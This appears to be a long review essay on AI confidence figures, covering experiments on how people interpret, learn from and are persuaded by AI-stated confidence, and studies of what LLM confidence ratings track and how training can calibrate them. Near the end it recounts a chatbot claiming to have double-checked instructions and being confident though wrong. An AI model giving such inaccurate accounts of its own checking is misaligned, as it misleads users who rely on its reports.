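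In a further experiment with 81 people, the researchers had the models rewrite their default explanations in a more or less confident tone, rather than asking them for reasons to be unsure. After the same selection of responses, the AUC was 0.678 for GPT-3.5 and 0.689 for PaLM 2. The benefit therefore doesn't depend on one way of producing the wording.

Real users of such an assistant might respond differently. With GPT-3.5's cutoffs and these questions, roughly half of the replies would begin with "I am not sure", compared with a third in the experiment. People might start to ignore the phrase, or find the assistant tiresome, as they did in the medical experiment with random expressions of doubt. They might also learn that the phrases were now informative and rely on them more, in which case the simulation would underestimate the benefit.

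Among the responses that the researchers kept, better estimates didn't make people's own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. People could tell more often that the AI was probably wrong, but they didn't know the right answer. The warning would be more useful to someone who can look the answer up.

### Missing numbers, old models and hard questions

No participant in these experiments saw a figure such as "90% confident", so the results show only what people infer without one. The researchers also asked participants for the probability that *this answer* was correct, so the responses don't show whether they would interpret a percentage from the AI the same way. It would be useful to know whether a long explanation can outweigh a low figure printed beneath it. The strong effect of "I am not sure" suggests that people would at least notice the figure, but in the experiment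 by Warren and colleagues, changing the confidence indicator from high to low barely changed how accurate people thought an answer was.

The models are also out of date, and no direct replication with newer ones seems to have appeared. Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found that current models are still more confident than accurate on average, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues found that newer models are not always better calibrated. However, both studies tested the confidence that models state rather than the internal probabilities that Steyvers and colleagues used.

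Recent studies differ widely on how much people's trust in an answer depends on whether it is correct. In the experiment by Warren and colleagues, the chatbot's correctness explained only about 0.2% of the variation in people's trust before they learned the truth. The topic of the question, such as houseplants or blood-pressure drugs, explained about 1.1%. By contrast, participants in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) rated genuine answers as far more accurate than made-up ones. They didn't give answers more credit when the system sometimes refused to answer, even though a refusal could mean that it only answers when it has good grounds.

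With some questions, people's ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones can even fall below chance. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) deliberately used questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong. When participants saw an AI's answer without explanation or sources, they agreed with 78% of the wrong answers and 67% of the right ones. An AUC of about 0.6 therefore describes people without special knowledge answering exam and trivia questions, not a fixed limit on how well people can judge an AI.

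Steyvers and colleagues chose their questions differently, aiming for a roughly even spread of model confidence. In ordinary use an assistant is confident most of the time, so this meant including more of the questions it was likely to get wrong. Participants who expected the accuracy they were used to would then have looked overconfident. How much this matters depends on the model:

| Model | Accuracy on the larger set | Accuracy on the questions used |
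|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 63% | 55% |
| PaLM 2 | 51% | 50% |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 63% |

The objection is strongest for GPT-4o, where people's calibration was already close to the model's, but it explains almost nothing for PaLM 2, where their calibration was worst. For GPT-3.5, adding back the missing eight points of accuracy would reduce people's calibration error from 26 points to 18 at best, still well above the model's 10. A broader version of the objection remains, because people may have formed their expectations on easier questions than those in MMLU, and choosing different MMLU questions would not have changed that.

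Someone who gave every trivia answer an 85% chance of being right would overestimate accuracy by 22 points on the questions used but be perfectly calibrated on the larger set. As assistants become more accurate, users' high estimates may come to match reality without users getting any better at spotting mistakes. The discrimination gap is less open to the objection about question selection, because the selection didn't exaggerate how well GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o separated right answers from wrong ones. Both models did this even better on the larger sets (AUCs of 0.78 and 0.85).

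### When a machine seems more confident than a person

People may also expect an AI to be confident before they read any explanation. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) tested this in seven preregistered experiments. Participants watched a supposed person and a supposed machine make a series of choices, and in most of the experiments they rated how confident each had seemed from 0 to 100. The two performed equally well because the researchers generated their choices in the same way.

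In the first three experiments, participants judged which of two patches of visual noise contained a faint striped pattern. In later experiments, they judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, or which emotion a face was showing.

| Task | Participants | Description of the machine | Machine's apparent confidence | Person's apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding the pattern, at human speed | 113 | Robot | 54.2 | 45.7 |
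| Finding the pattern, at machine speed | 109 | Robot | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Finding the pattern, at machine speed | 56 | Computer algorithm | 56.8 | 48.0 |
| Comparing country populations | 59 | Computer algorithm | 63.2 | 59.1 |
| Naming emotions | 60 | Computer algorithm | 69.9 | 70.3 |

The machine seemed more confident in every task except naming emotions, where there was no significant difference overall. The difference was only about four points in the country quiz, the task most similar to asking a chatbot a factual question. In another experiment, 52 people received advice on the pattern task and changed their answers more often when they thought the advice came from an algorithm.

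Colombatto and Fleming attribute the difference in apparent confidence between machines and people mainly to what people believe about a machine's accuracy. In the last experiment, 57 people first watched two algorithms, one right 54% of the time and the other 79%. Both were then right about 65% of the time, but the one that had started out more accurate still seemed more confident, by 58.9 to 55.1. This is good evidence that beliefs about accuracy can affect apparent confidence, but it doesn't show that they explain the whole difference between machines and people, which was two to three times as large as this gap in the other pattern experiments.

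Apparent confidence differs from the perceived confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured, because an observer can think that a machine is very sure of an answer and also that the answer is wrong. The ratings of apparent confidence are closer to a reading of confidence as conviction, and they suggest that people may assume a fair amount of conviction before an assistant has said anything about its confidence. However, the machines in these experiments were not chatbots, and they only highlighted a choice without explaining it.

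Speed strongly affected perceived confidence, and both people and machines seemed more confident when they chose faster. In the chatbot experiment by Tan and colleagues, the fastest replies seemed the least thoughtful. These findings are compatible if people think a quick answer shows conviction and a slow one shows effort. An assistant that pauses for 20 seconds and then writes "90% confident" would show signs of both effort and conviction. A user who thinks the number measures how much the assistant checked could find it more convincing than a user who thinks it measures conviction.

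Colombatto and Fleming suggest that telling users how accurate a system is overall could prevent inflated impressions of its confidence. The loan experiment by He and colleagues gives some reason to doubt this, because stating the AI's accuracy hardly changed how often people followed its recommendations. However, they didn't ask participants how confident the AI seemed.

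## How users' reading changes with experience

Telling people an AI's overall accuracy did little to change how they used it, but they might learn more from watching it get answers right and wrong. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether 200 people could learn from experience alone how reliable an AI's confidence figures were.

On each of 50 trials, participants watched colored dots move for one second. They then saw the AI's answer as to which color had the most dots, with a confidence figure rounded to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the AI was correct, found out immediately whether their judgment was right, and earned one cent if it was. The colors actually had equal numbers of dots, so the confidence figure was the only useful clue.

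The AI was right half the time for every participant, but its confidence figures followed a different pattern in each of the four groups. The typical figures below are calculated from the experiment's settings, before rounding.

| AI | Typical figure when right | Typical figure when wrong | People's accuracy, first ten trials | People's accuracy, last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
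| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People who used the overconfident AI accepted 62% of its wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. Those who used the reversed AI did worse than guessing at first, because they tended to believe its high confidence figures.

The average of 69% for the reversed AI combines two very different groups. Li and Steyvers counted people as non-learners if they were right on 60% or fewer of the last 20 trials. That applied to 44% of people with the reversed AI and fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. By the end, most non-learners were ignoring the AI's confidence figures, which was better than continuing to trust high ones.

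### An unusually clear signal

These results are impressive for about nine minutes of practice, but the figures were much easier to learn from than a real assistant's. The standard AI was right about 96% of the time when it stated 60%, and wrong about as often when it stated 40%, so it was not calibrated in the usual sense. People only had to learn that a figure above 50% meant the AI was right and a lower one meant it was wrong. For the overconfident and underconfident AIs, they had to learn a different cutoff, at about 75% or 25%.

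In the dot experiment, the confidence figures of the three AIs that weren't reversed separated right answers from wrong ones almost perfectly (AUC above 0.99). The language models in the study of the calibration gap had AUCs of 0.75 to 0.78. If the dot experiment's figures for right and wrong answers had overlapped enough to lower the AUC to 0.75, even a perfect learner would have judged the AI correctly only about 68% of the time, instead of 97%. Participants would probably also have learned more slowly, because each piece of feedback would have been less informative.

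The overconfident AI was wrong about three times in four when it stated 70% confidence, but almost never when it stated 90%. So it also lacked the fault that matters most for the painkiller question, which is being wrong at very high stated confidence. Only people who used the reversed AI had to learn that a very high figure could be a bad sign, and they were the group that struggled.

### From stated to perceived confidence

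Li and Steyvers explain the learning with a model that turns the stated figure, $c$, into the person's perceived chance that the AI is right, $v$:

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v} = b + w \cdot \log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The expression on each side is the *log-odds* of a probability, which is zero at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%. The number $b$ is the person's baseline trust, which raises or lowers their estimate whatever figure the AI states. The number $w$ is how strongly they respond to that figure. Someone with $b = 0$ and $w = 1$ adopts the AI's figure as their own estimate, someone with $w = 0$ ignores it, and someone with a negative $w$ gives lower estimates when the AI states higher figures.

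At the start, $b$ averaged 0.60 and $w$ averaged 0.69. A stated 90% has log-odds of 2.20, so the formula gives 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.20 = 2.12, or about 89%. A person with these average values would read high figures almost as stated but low ones as much higher, taking a stated 50% as about 65% and a stated 30% as about 50%.

After each trial, both numbers change in proportion to the *prediction error*, the difference between the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong) and the person's estimate:

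$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v) \qquad\quad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $g$ is the outcome, and $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ are learning rates, which can differ depending on whether the AI was right. Suppose the overconfident AI states 60% and is wrong. A person with average starting values would have read that 60% as a 71% chance of being right, so the prediction error is −0.71. With the average learning rates for that group (0.46 for $b$ and 0.05 for $w$), $b$ falls to 0.27 and $w$ to 0.68. The person would now read another 60% as 63%, and a 90% as 85% instead of 89%, although they have not seen the AI make a mistake at 90%.

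By the last trial, the same figure meant very different things to people with different AIs:

| Stated confidence | Perceived chance at the start | After 50 trials, overconfident AI | After 50 trials, underconfident AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 1% | 53% |
| 50% | 65% | 13% | 92% |
| 90% | 89% | 99% | over 99% |

These values describe an average person, but people varied widely at the start, with a standard deviation of 0.56 for $b$ and 1.8 for $w$. Someone one standard deviation above the average in $w$ would read 90% as nearly certain, while someone one below would read it as about 14%. If $w$ followed a bell curve with that spread, about a third of people would have started with a negative value, and the average perceived chance at a stated 90% would have been roughly 69%, rather than the 89% for an average person. The first few choices were probably too haphazard to show clearly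 what each person believed, since it is hard to believe that so many people thought a confident AI was probably wrong.

The participants also never gave a percentage. The model treats a perceived chance of 65% as a 65% probability of pressing "Correct", but someone who believes the AI is 65% likely to be right should press "Correct" every time. A very steep curve at the end could therefore mean that people had become more certain, or that they had found a cutoff and kept to it. The model predicted 75% of individual choices, so it is a good summary of what people did but a less direct measure of what they thought the number meant.

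### Did people start with a single-answer reading?

The average starting values suggest that people first read a confidence figure as roughly the chance that the answer is right, but expect the AI to be right somewhat more often than a low figure implies. They then seem to adjust their reading to match the record they observe. Experience would thus turn a single-answer reading into something like a track-record reading, since after 50 trials people know roughly how often the AI has been right when it stated 50%.

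The early results for the standard AI don't fit this well. Someone who took its figures literally would have pressed "Correct" above 50% and "Wrong" below it, and scored about 97% from the first trial. People actually scored 62% in the first ten trials and accepted nearly half of the wrong answers, which typically came with a figure of about 27%. Some participants may have relied on their own impressions of the dots until they noticed that these were useless. Others may have taken the figure as a vague sign of conviction, and read 27% as weak support rather than as "probably wrong". The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities, because $w$ is positive whenever a higher figure makes people more likely to accept an answer.

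People can learn to use a figure without being told what it is a percentage *of*. This may help explain why people learned so little from years of rain forecasts about what "a 30% chance of rain" means. Someone can learn from experience when to carry an umbrella and still choose the wrong definition in a survey. A developer who only wants users to act sensibly might therefore worry less about definitions, provided users get enough feedback.

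### When nobody reveals the right answer

People mostly ask an assistant about things they don't know, so they often can't tell whether it was right. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters. In the third of its four experiments, 420 students answered 30 reasoning questions and then got advice on five of them. Some discussed the questions with GPT-4.5, instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, it argued for the right answer every time with some students and for the wrong answer every time with others. On the fifth, which the student had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, it always argued for a wrong answer. In half of the groups, students learned the right answer after each conversation.

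| | AI persuaded students after four right answers | AI persuaded students after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

When students received feedback, the AI with a good record was much more persuasive than the one with a bad record. Without feedback, the AI that had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one that had always been right (the difference in the second row isn't significant). Feedback also mattered for other students, who saw only a one-line hint giving the AI's answer without an argument. The hint persuaded 25% of them after a good record and 6% after a bad one, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback.

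In an earlier experiment without feedback, students rated the frequency of the AI's errors at 4.0 out of 7 when it had always been wrong and 3.0 when it had always been right. Yet on the last question, the always-wrong AI persuaded 89% of students and the always-right AI persuaded 90%. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been dimly aware that the AI was unreliable, but not enough to change what they did. If so, a survey asking users whether they have learned to be skeptical would overstate how skeptically they behave.

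None of these students saw a confidence figure, and one might have helped them. When an assistant states 90% confidence in something the user knows is false, the user can see that its confidence is unreliable. But an earlier experiment that Li and Steyvers cite suggests that users usually need more than this to judge an AI's calibration. Participants guessed which of three American cities a photo showed, saw an AI's answer with a percentage, and could change their minds. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third. After ten photos without feedback, people found it hard to tell whether the AI was underconfident, calibrated or overconfident. Those with the overconfident AI then accepted more of its wrong answers.

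A second version of the photo experiment told people whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident and gave them feedback on the ten practice photos. Most people now recognized the problem, but they didn't adjust for it well. With the overconfident AI, they accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones. Their accuracy rose by only 8.0 percentage points after they saw the AI's advice, compared with 12.5 for people who had a calibrated AI. This conflicts with the dot experiment, in which people compensated for overconfidence almost perfectly. The photo AI's figures stayed within 15 points of their average, so there was less difference between a good figure and a bad one. Ten answers were also far too few for people to discover a ten-point error themselves, since an AI that is right 80% of the time will get seven or fewer out of ten right about a third of the time.

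### Following the label on logic puzzles

People also follow confidence indicators that are almost useless. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues found this in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, a study of 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers, saw a simulated AI's suggestion with a statement that the AI was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right on ten puzzles. Its confidence was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one on eight puzzles, the reverse on seven, and medium on the other five.

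When the AI was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, its advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points. When it was more confident in its wrong answers, the gain was only 2 points. Fregosi and colleagues also looked at puzzles that people had first got wrong on their own, and scored how often they rejected correct advice relative to how often they accepted it. A score above 1 means they rejected it more often. The score was 0.54 when the AI was more confident in its correct answers and 6.29 when it was more confident in its wrong ones, because people rejected correct answers that the AI had sounded unsure of.

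The paper calls the eight cases "calibrated" and the seven "miscalibrated", although calibration applies only to sets of answers. We would expect the gap between 20 points and 2 from anyone who accepts confident advice and ignores hesitant advice. The gap shows that people followed the labels. This is still useful to know, because the high and low labels were barely better than a coin toss over the whole set, and people would have done best to ignore them.

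Participants couldn't easily have discovered the mismatch between confidence and correctness, since Fregosi and colleagues don't mention giving them any feedback. The puzzle results therefore don't contradict the dot experiment, because the participants remained in the position of someone on the first few trials. Fregosi and colleagues think people sensed the mismatch anyway, because they rated the advice as slightly more useful when confidence and correctness agreed (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). A difference that small could have another cause, such as those cases including more of the confident right answers that people found easy to accept. The confidence labels were also words, so the result may not apply to percentages.

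### Rare, late and one-sided feedback

Ordinary use of an assistant falls between constant feedback and none. A programmer finds out within seconds whether the code runs. Jones and colleagues point out that advice about money, diet or careers may take much longer to prove right or wrong, and that the outcome also depends on many other things. A rejected job applicant, for example, learns little about whether the AI's advice on the cover letter was good.

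Even when feedback is clear, a user may need a lot of it to judge whether an assistant's stated confidence is accurate. Suppose the assistant states 90% confidence in its answers about drug doses but is right only 70% of the time. A user who checks ten of these answers has about a 15% chance of finding at most one mistake, which is consistent with 90% accuracy. If a user learns the truth about only one answer in ten, they have to ask 500 questions to get feedback on 50.

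Whether users check an answer probably also depends on the stated confidence. Someone who looks up answers given at 60% but not at 90% will gradually learn how often the 60% answers are right, but their reading of 90% won't change because they never discover the mistakes made at that level. The experiments with feedback avoided this problem by revealing the correct answer every time, whatever the participant had decided. An interface could partly do the same by occasionally inviting users to check a high-confidence answer, although few would want to when they are in a hurry.

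### After a run of confident mistakes

When people do discover that a confident answer was wrong, the effect can last. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) describes a betting game with 60 made-up questions that nobody could look up. Participants saw the AI's answer and a confidence percentage, decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on their decision, and then learned the truth. Some participants saw normal answers throughout. Others saw ten normal answers, then five wrong ones with stated confidence between 70% and 100%, and then 45 normal answers.

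The five confident mistakes lowered people's bets by an estimated 1.4 cents, and the bets did not recover. Over the last 20 questions, people who had seen the mistakes bet an average of 5.3 cents, compared with 6.8 cents for people who had seen none. Five correct answers given with confidence between 10% and 40% lowered bets less, but they still reduced later earnings. People who had seen them earned 4.2 cents per question, compared with 4.0 cents for people who had seen the confident mistakes and 5.2 cents for people who had seen neither.

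This seems to conflict with the dot experiment, in which people adapted within 50 trials. With learning rates as high as those in the model, five bad answers should have had little effect after 45 good ones. But people in the betting game did relearn how to judge the AI. Over the last 20 questions, those who had seen the five mistakes judged it correctly 90% of the time, almost as often as the others (92%), though they bet less on each judgment.

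Dhuliawala and colleagues use the bets as a measure of trust in the AI. But people could also bet that the AI was wrong, so a low bet may instead show that they had become less sure of their own ability to interpret its figures. The dot experiment could not detect such a loss of confidence, because every correct judgment earned one cent. Someone who has once been misled by "90% confident" may still interpret it in much the same way but feel less comfortable acting on it.

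The number of mistakes also mattered. One confident mistake lowered bets by 0.5 cents, which wasn't significant, and three lowered them by 0.8 cents. But Warren and colleagues found that trust fell sharply after they revealed a single error. Their participants had seen only that one answer from the chatbot, while people in the betting game had already seen the AI answer ten questions.

The game doesn't show how people react to the ordinary mistakes of a calibrated assistant. In its normal periods, the AI was never wrong when it stated more than 55% confidence, so the five mistakes broke a perfect record. A calibrated AI would be extremely unlikely to give five wrong answers in a row at around 85% confidence, so it was reasonable to suspect that something had changed. When a calibrated assistant states 90% confidence, it will be wrong about one time in ten. Its users might learn to expect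 that, or they might lose a little confidence in it each time.

### Lessons from another topic

In the betting game, distrust also spread from one topic to another. In one version, the AI answered trivia and math questions but made confident mistakes on only one of these topics. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that topic and by 0.53 cents, more than half as much, on the other.

People also carry general beliefs about an AI's accuracy from one task to the next. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people worked with one simulated AI on three tasks, in varying order. The AI was right 30% of the time when checking grammar, 60% when planning trips and 90% when answering questions about pictures. It showed no confidence figures. Before each task, and after feedback on each of the ten answers, people estimated how likely the AI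 was to get the next answer right. Those whose estimates were 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates 3 to 4 points higher.

Biswas and colleagues compare this with a perfectly rational user who starts afresh with each task. That standard may be too strict, because an assistant that is good at one task is often good at others, so some carryover is sensible. It misled users here only because the researchers had made the assistant's accuracy so different across tasks.

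Within each task, people adjusted their estimates only about half as much as they should have. Suppose someone starts at 70% and gives that estimate as much weight as ten observed answers. After one mistake, their estimate should drop to 7 out of 11, or about 64%. With half that adjustment, it would drop only to about 67%.

*The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed the same data and found a more uneven pattern than the average suggests. In 67.3% of cases, people didn't change their estimate at all after feedback. When they did, the adjustments were close to the right size on average. Some of the people who kept their estimate may have learned nothing, while others may have changed their minds by too little to bother moving a slider.

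Learning looks slower and patchier here than in the dot experiment. Part of the reason may be that Biswas and colleagues had people report their beliefs, whereas Li and Steyvers inferred beliefs from choices. The tasks also differed. People can discover a rule when a confidence figure almost perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, but they can only estimate an average when an AI is right 60% of the time and gives no figure to show which answers are right.

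None of these experiments tests whether people who have learned what "90%" means on one topic apply that meaning to another. Li and Steyvers list such transfer as an open question. The spread of distrust and the carryover of general beliefs both suggest that people would apply it, at least in part. A user of the assistant in the invented record of general questions and drug doses could learn from months of general questions that "90% confident" was, if anything, too low, and then apply that lesson to the painkiller question, where the figure is much too high.

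## What a model's stated figure tracks

Users who learn from experience what "90% confident" means are learning about the process that produces the number. If an assistant's figures rise and fall with its chance of being right, users can roughly read each figure as the chance that a single answer is correct, and they only have to correct for over- or underconfidence. If the figures track something else, they can mislead even users who understand percentages perfectly.

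Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, compared how well a model's confidence rating predicts whether its answer is correct and whether the model will commit to it. Each model first answered a question and rated its confidence, before being told about the next step. It was then shown its answer again and chose either to *commit*, which meant a fictitious user would see the answer, or to *abstain*, which meant the user would see "I don't know". Commitment here means willingness to give someone the answer, not how much the model checked it.

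The eight models included GPT-4o, Gemma 4 31B and Gemini 3 Flash, and four of them wrote out their reasoning before answering. For each model, Kumaran calculated one AUC for how well the ratings separated answers the model later committed to from those it withheld, and another for how well they separated right answers from wrong ones. The first AUC was higher by an average of 0.16 across 46 combinations of model, question set, prompt and rating format. For confidence calculated from token probabilities, the difference was indistinguishable from zero.

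The four models that answered without reasoning rated their confidence both on a scale from 0 to 100 and on a scale of ten labels, and the format made no significant difference to the gap. On one set of questions, Gemma 4 rated its confidence at 100 more than 98% of the time. The reasoning models used only the labels, so the study provides no direct evidence about the percentages they write. This is an important limitation because most leading assistants now reason before they answer.

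### Commitment or a mistaken estimate

The gap could arise even if the stated figure is only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model reports its estimated chance of being right and abstains whenever that estimate is below 60%. The estimate will predict abstention perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but it might predict correctness with an AUC of only 0.7, which would leave a gap of 0.3.

Kumaran therefore removed the part of each rating that token probabilities could account for. In the models that answered without reasoning, what remained of the labelled ratings still predicted abstention (a median AUC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). The ratings evidently contained information beyond what was in the token probabilities.

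This still doesn't fully separate commitment from a mistaken belief. A model that wrongly believes a painkiller dose is correct will rate that answer highly and also give it to the user, so its mistake will look like commitment. Kumaran grants that a poor estimate of correctness is still a kind of confidence, and claims only that the ratings follow the model's later behavior more closely than they follow the truth. The distinction hardly matters to the person asking about the dose, because either way part of the figure comes from something that has no bearing on whether the dose is right.

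Kumaran also examined Gemma 4's internal activity just after it had answered, before any mention of abstaining. A simple classifier trained on this activity predicted the model's later choice of whether to abstain with an AUC of 0.94, and the correctness of its answer with an AUC of 0.66. The comparison is a little unfair, because the choice depends only on the model, while correctness also depends on facts the model may not have. Kumaran got stronger evidence by finding a pattern of activity specific to the confidence ratings and changing it. Pushing the model towards the low-confidence end of the pattern made it abstain more often.

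An earlier paper, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026), showed that internal confidence affects what a model does. The researchers gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions with four possible answers and the option to abstain. The model normally abstained on 28% of them, but it abstained on 66.5% when the researchers shifted its internal activity towards low confidence and on 7.0% when they shifted it towards high confidence. They derived these shifts from the model's probabilities for each option, so the experiment concerns internal confidence, not written figures. But in all four models they analyzed, the confidence ratings also helped to predict abstention, although they were worse than token probabilities at separating right answers from wrong ones.

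GPT-4o's willingness to answer was a fairly weak guide to whether its answers were right. It got 64% of the questions right when it had to answer all of them. When it could abstain, it withheld 57% of its answers, and only 69% of the rest were right. It also didn't apply a stated confidence threshold literally. When told to answer only if it was more than about 46% confident, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at 80% confidence, as measured from its token probabilities.

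### "Might" in words, 5 out of 5 in numbers

In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026), Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi found a much larger difference between words and numbers. They gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, short puzzles such as one about a pencil in a red, white or blue box. If the pencil isn't in the red or white box, it must be in the blue one. If the model is told only that the pencil isn't in the white box, it should express doubt.

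On 300 uncertain puzzles, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14% of the time when it completed a sentence in words (writing "is" instead of "might be", for example), 27% when it could answer "I don't know", and 80% when it rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The researchers counted only a 5 as certain, so the model gave the highest confidence rating on most of the puzzles it couldn't solve.

Mazzaccara and colleagues also identified 20 internal features that made the model express doubt, and strengthened them. This corrected 32 of 34 errors in confidence stated in words and 30 of 82 failures to say "I don't know", but only one of the 241 wrong numeric scores. They conclude that the model expresses certainty unless a small set of features overrides that default, and that the default was too strong for these features in the numeric format.

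The 80% is less clear-cut than it looks because the prompt asked how confident the model was "about the answer to the yes/no question" and required a score without a written answer first. The model could have been entirely confident that the answer was "impossible to tell". The result also comes from one small model with its reasoning turned off, using a five-point scale instead of a percentage. It doesn't contradict Kumaran, who compared numbers with rating-scale labels rather than ordinary sentences, and measured what the ratings tracked rather than how high they were.

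### Confidence after a bad performance

If a confidence figure summarized a track record, it should fall after a run of failures. In *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025) asked people and chatbots to predict their scores before a task and estimate them afterwards. One task was to guess what 20 quick sketches showed, and another was to answer 22 two-option trivia questions.

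| Task | Who | Prediction | Actual score | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches | People | 13.1 | 12.4 | 12.9 |
| Sketches | ChatGPT | 13.2 | 12.5 | 16.1 |
| Sketches | Gemini | 10.0 | 0.9 | 14.4 |
| Trivia | People | 11.2 | 11.5 | 9.7 |
| Trivia | ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.8 | 17.2 |
| Trivia | Gemini | 14.8 | 9.8 | 16.5 |
| Trivia | Claude Sonnet | 14.1 | 16.2 | 15.1 |
| Trivia | Claude Haiku | 14.8 | 13.2 | 13.7 |

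Gemini recognized fewer than one sketch in 20 and then raised its estimate of its score. But Haiku's estimates became more accurate after both of its tasks, and Sonnet's after one of its two, while people's trivia estimates went from about right to too low. Bittel therefore oversimplifies in *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, the university's account of the research, when he reports that only the humans appeared able to adjust their expectations.

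Nobody received feedback during the main part of the tasks, so the chatbots had no record to consult. People could at least notice that a question felt hard. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a chatbot would ignore a list of its own mistakes, but it does suggest that these figures weren't a running tally of results. An assistant answering the public is often in the same position, because users rarely report back on whether the answer was right. (Its figures could still match its record if its developer had built that in during training.)

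Gemini's ratings of individual sketches were more informative than its totals. They separated its right guesses from its wrong ones with an AUC of 0.74, not significantly different from the 0.79 for people. Gemini's AUC is uncertain, however, because it made so few right guesses.

### One model, three degrees of overconfidence

The chatbots in that research date from 2023 to early 2025. Newer models are very well calibrated on some tasks and less so on others, as three results for versions of GPT-5.6 Sol from the second half of 2026 show.

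- In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), its average stated confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy.
- In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), a test of AI agents answering questions, it stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time.
- Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had it attempt 100 open conjectures in geometry. It gave itself an average 62% chance of settling each one and succeeded with about 10%.

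The last result partly reflects how the researchers chose the conjectures. They had the model pick problems it estimated it had at least a 50% chance of solving, which favors problems where that estimate was too high. Even so, the three results together are a real example of the pattern in the invented record of general questions and drug doses.

Models also differ in whether they overstate or understate their confidence. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), models had to name the author of a text. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash stated 43% confidence on average but was right 5% of the time. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were underconfident, and fewer than one in 200 of their answers named the wrong person with 80% confidence or more. In the test of 15 models by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, five had a larger squared error than someone who guesses at random among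 four options and always states 25%. On questions such as the color of a particular street kiosk on a particular day, the better models tended to state 25% but guessed right more often than that.

### Hearing conviction and needing a chance

If an assistant's figures behave like the ratings in Kumaran's tests, reading "90% confident" as "I stand by this answer" is more accurate than reading it as a 90% chance that the answer is correct. But a user asking the painkiller question needs to know how often the assistant stands by a wrong dose.

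None of these studies measured whether the figure rises when a model checks more, so they don't show that a high figure reflects effort. In an interview for the Psychonomic Society's *The overconfidence of LLMs*, the psychologist Daniel Oppenheimer recalled asking a chatbot to double-check some instructions for submitting a paper. It replied that it had done so and was confident, but it was wrong.

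The single-answer reading also has some basis, because stated confidence usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than chance. Its defenders can add that developers can change what a figure tracks by training the model to state figures closer to the probability that its answer is correct.

### Rewarding an accurate figure

Developers often train reasoning models by rewarding them with 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as knowledge, and a wrong answer costs nothing extra however confidently the model states it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtracted a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

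$$R = a - (q - a)^2$$

Here $a$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $q$ is the stated confidence. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of being right. Stating 90% earns an average reward of 0.45, while stating 70% earns 0.49, the highest average possible for that answer. In general, stating the true chance earns an average reward equal to its square, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating how likely it is.

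Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, was trained on questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, then tested on similar questions and on six other question sets. The table shows the expected calibration error (ECE), which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Source of the figure | Similar questions | Other question sets |
|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 0.53 | 0.40 |
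| Model rewarded only for right answers | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities of that model's answer | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier judging that model's answers | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Model also rewarded for accurate confidence | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The new reward almost eliminated the error on familiar questions but lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, the figures were still off by 21 points on average, though ordinary training had made them much worse. The separate classifier, a second model that only estimates whether the first is right, showed a similar pattern. Both methods can therefore make the single-answer reading approximately true for the kinds of question in the training data. For a question about a painkiller, it matters whether that data included medical questions.

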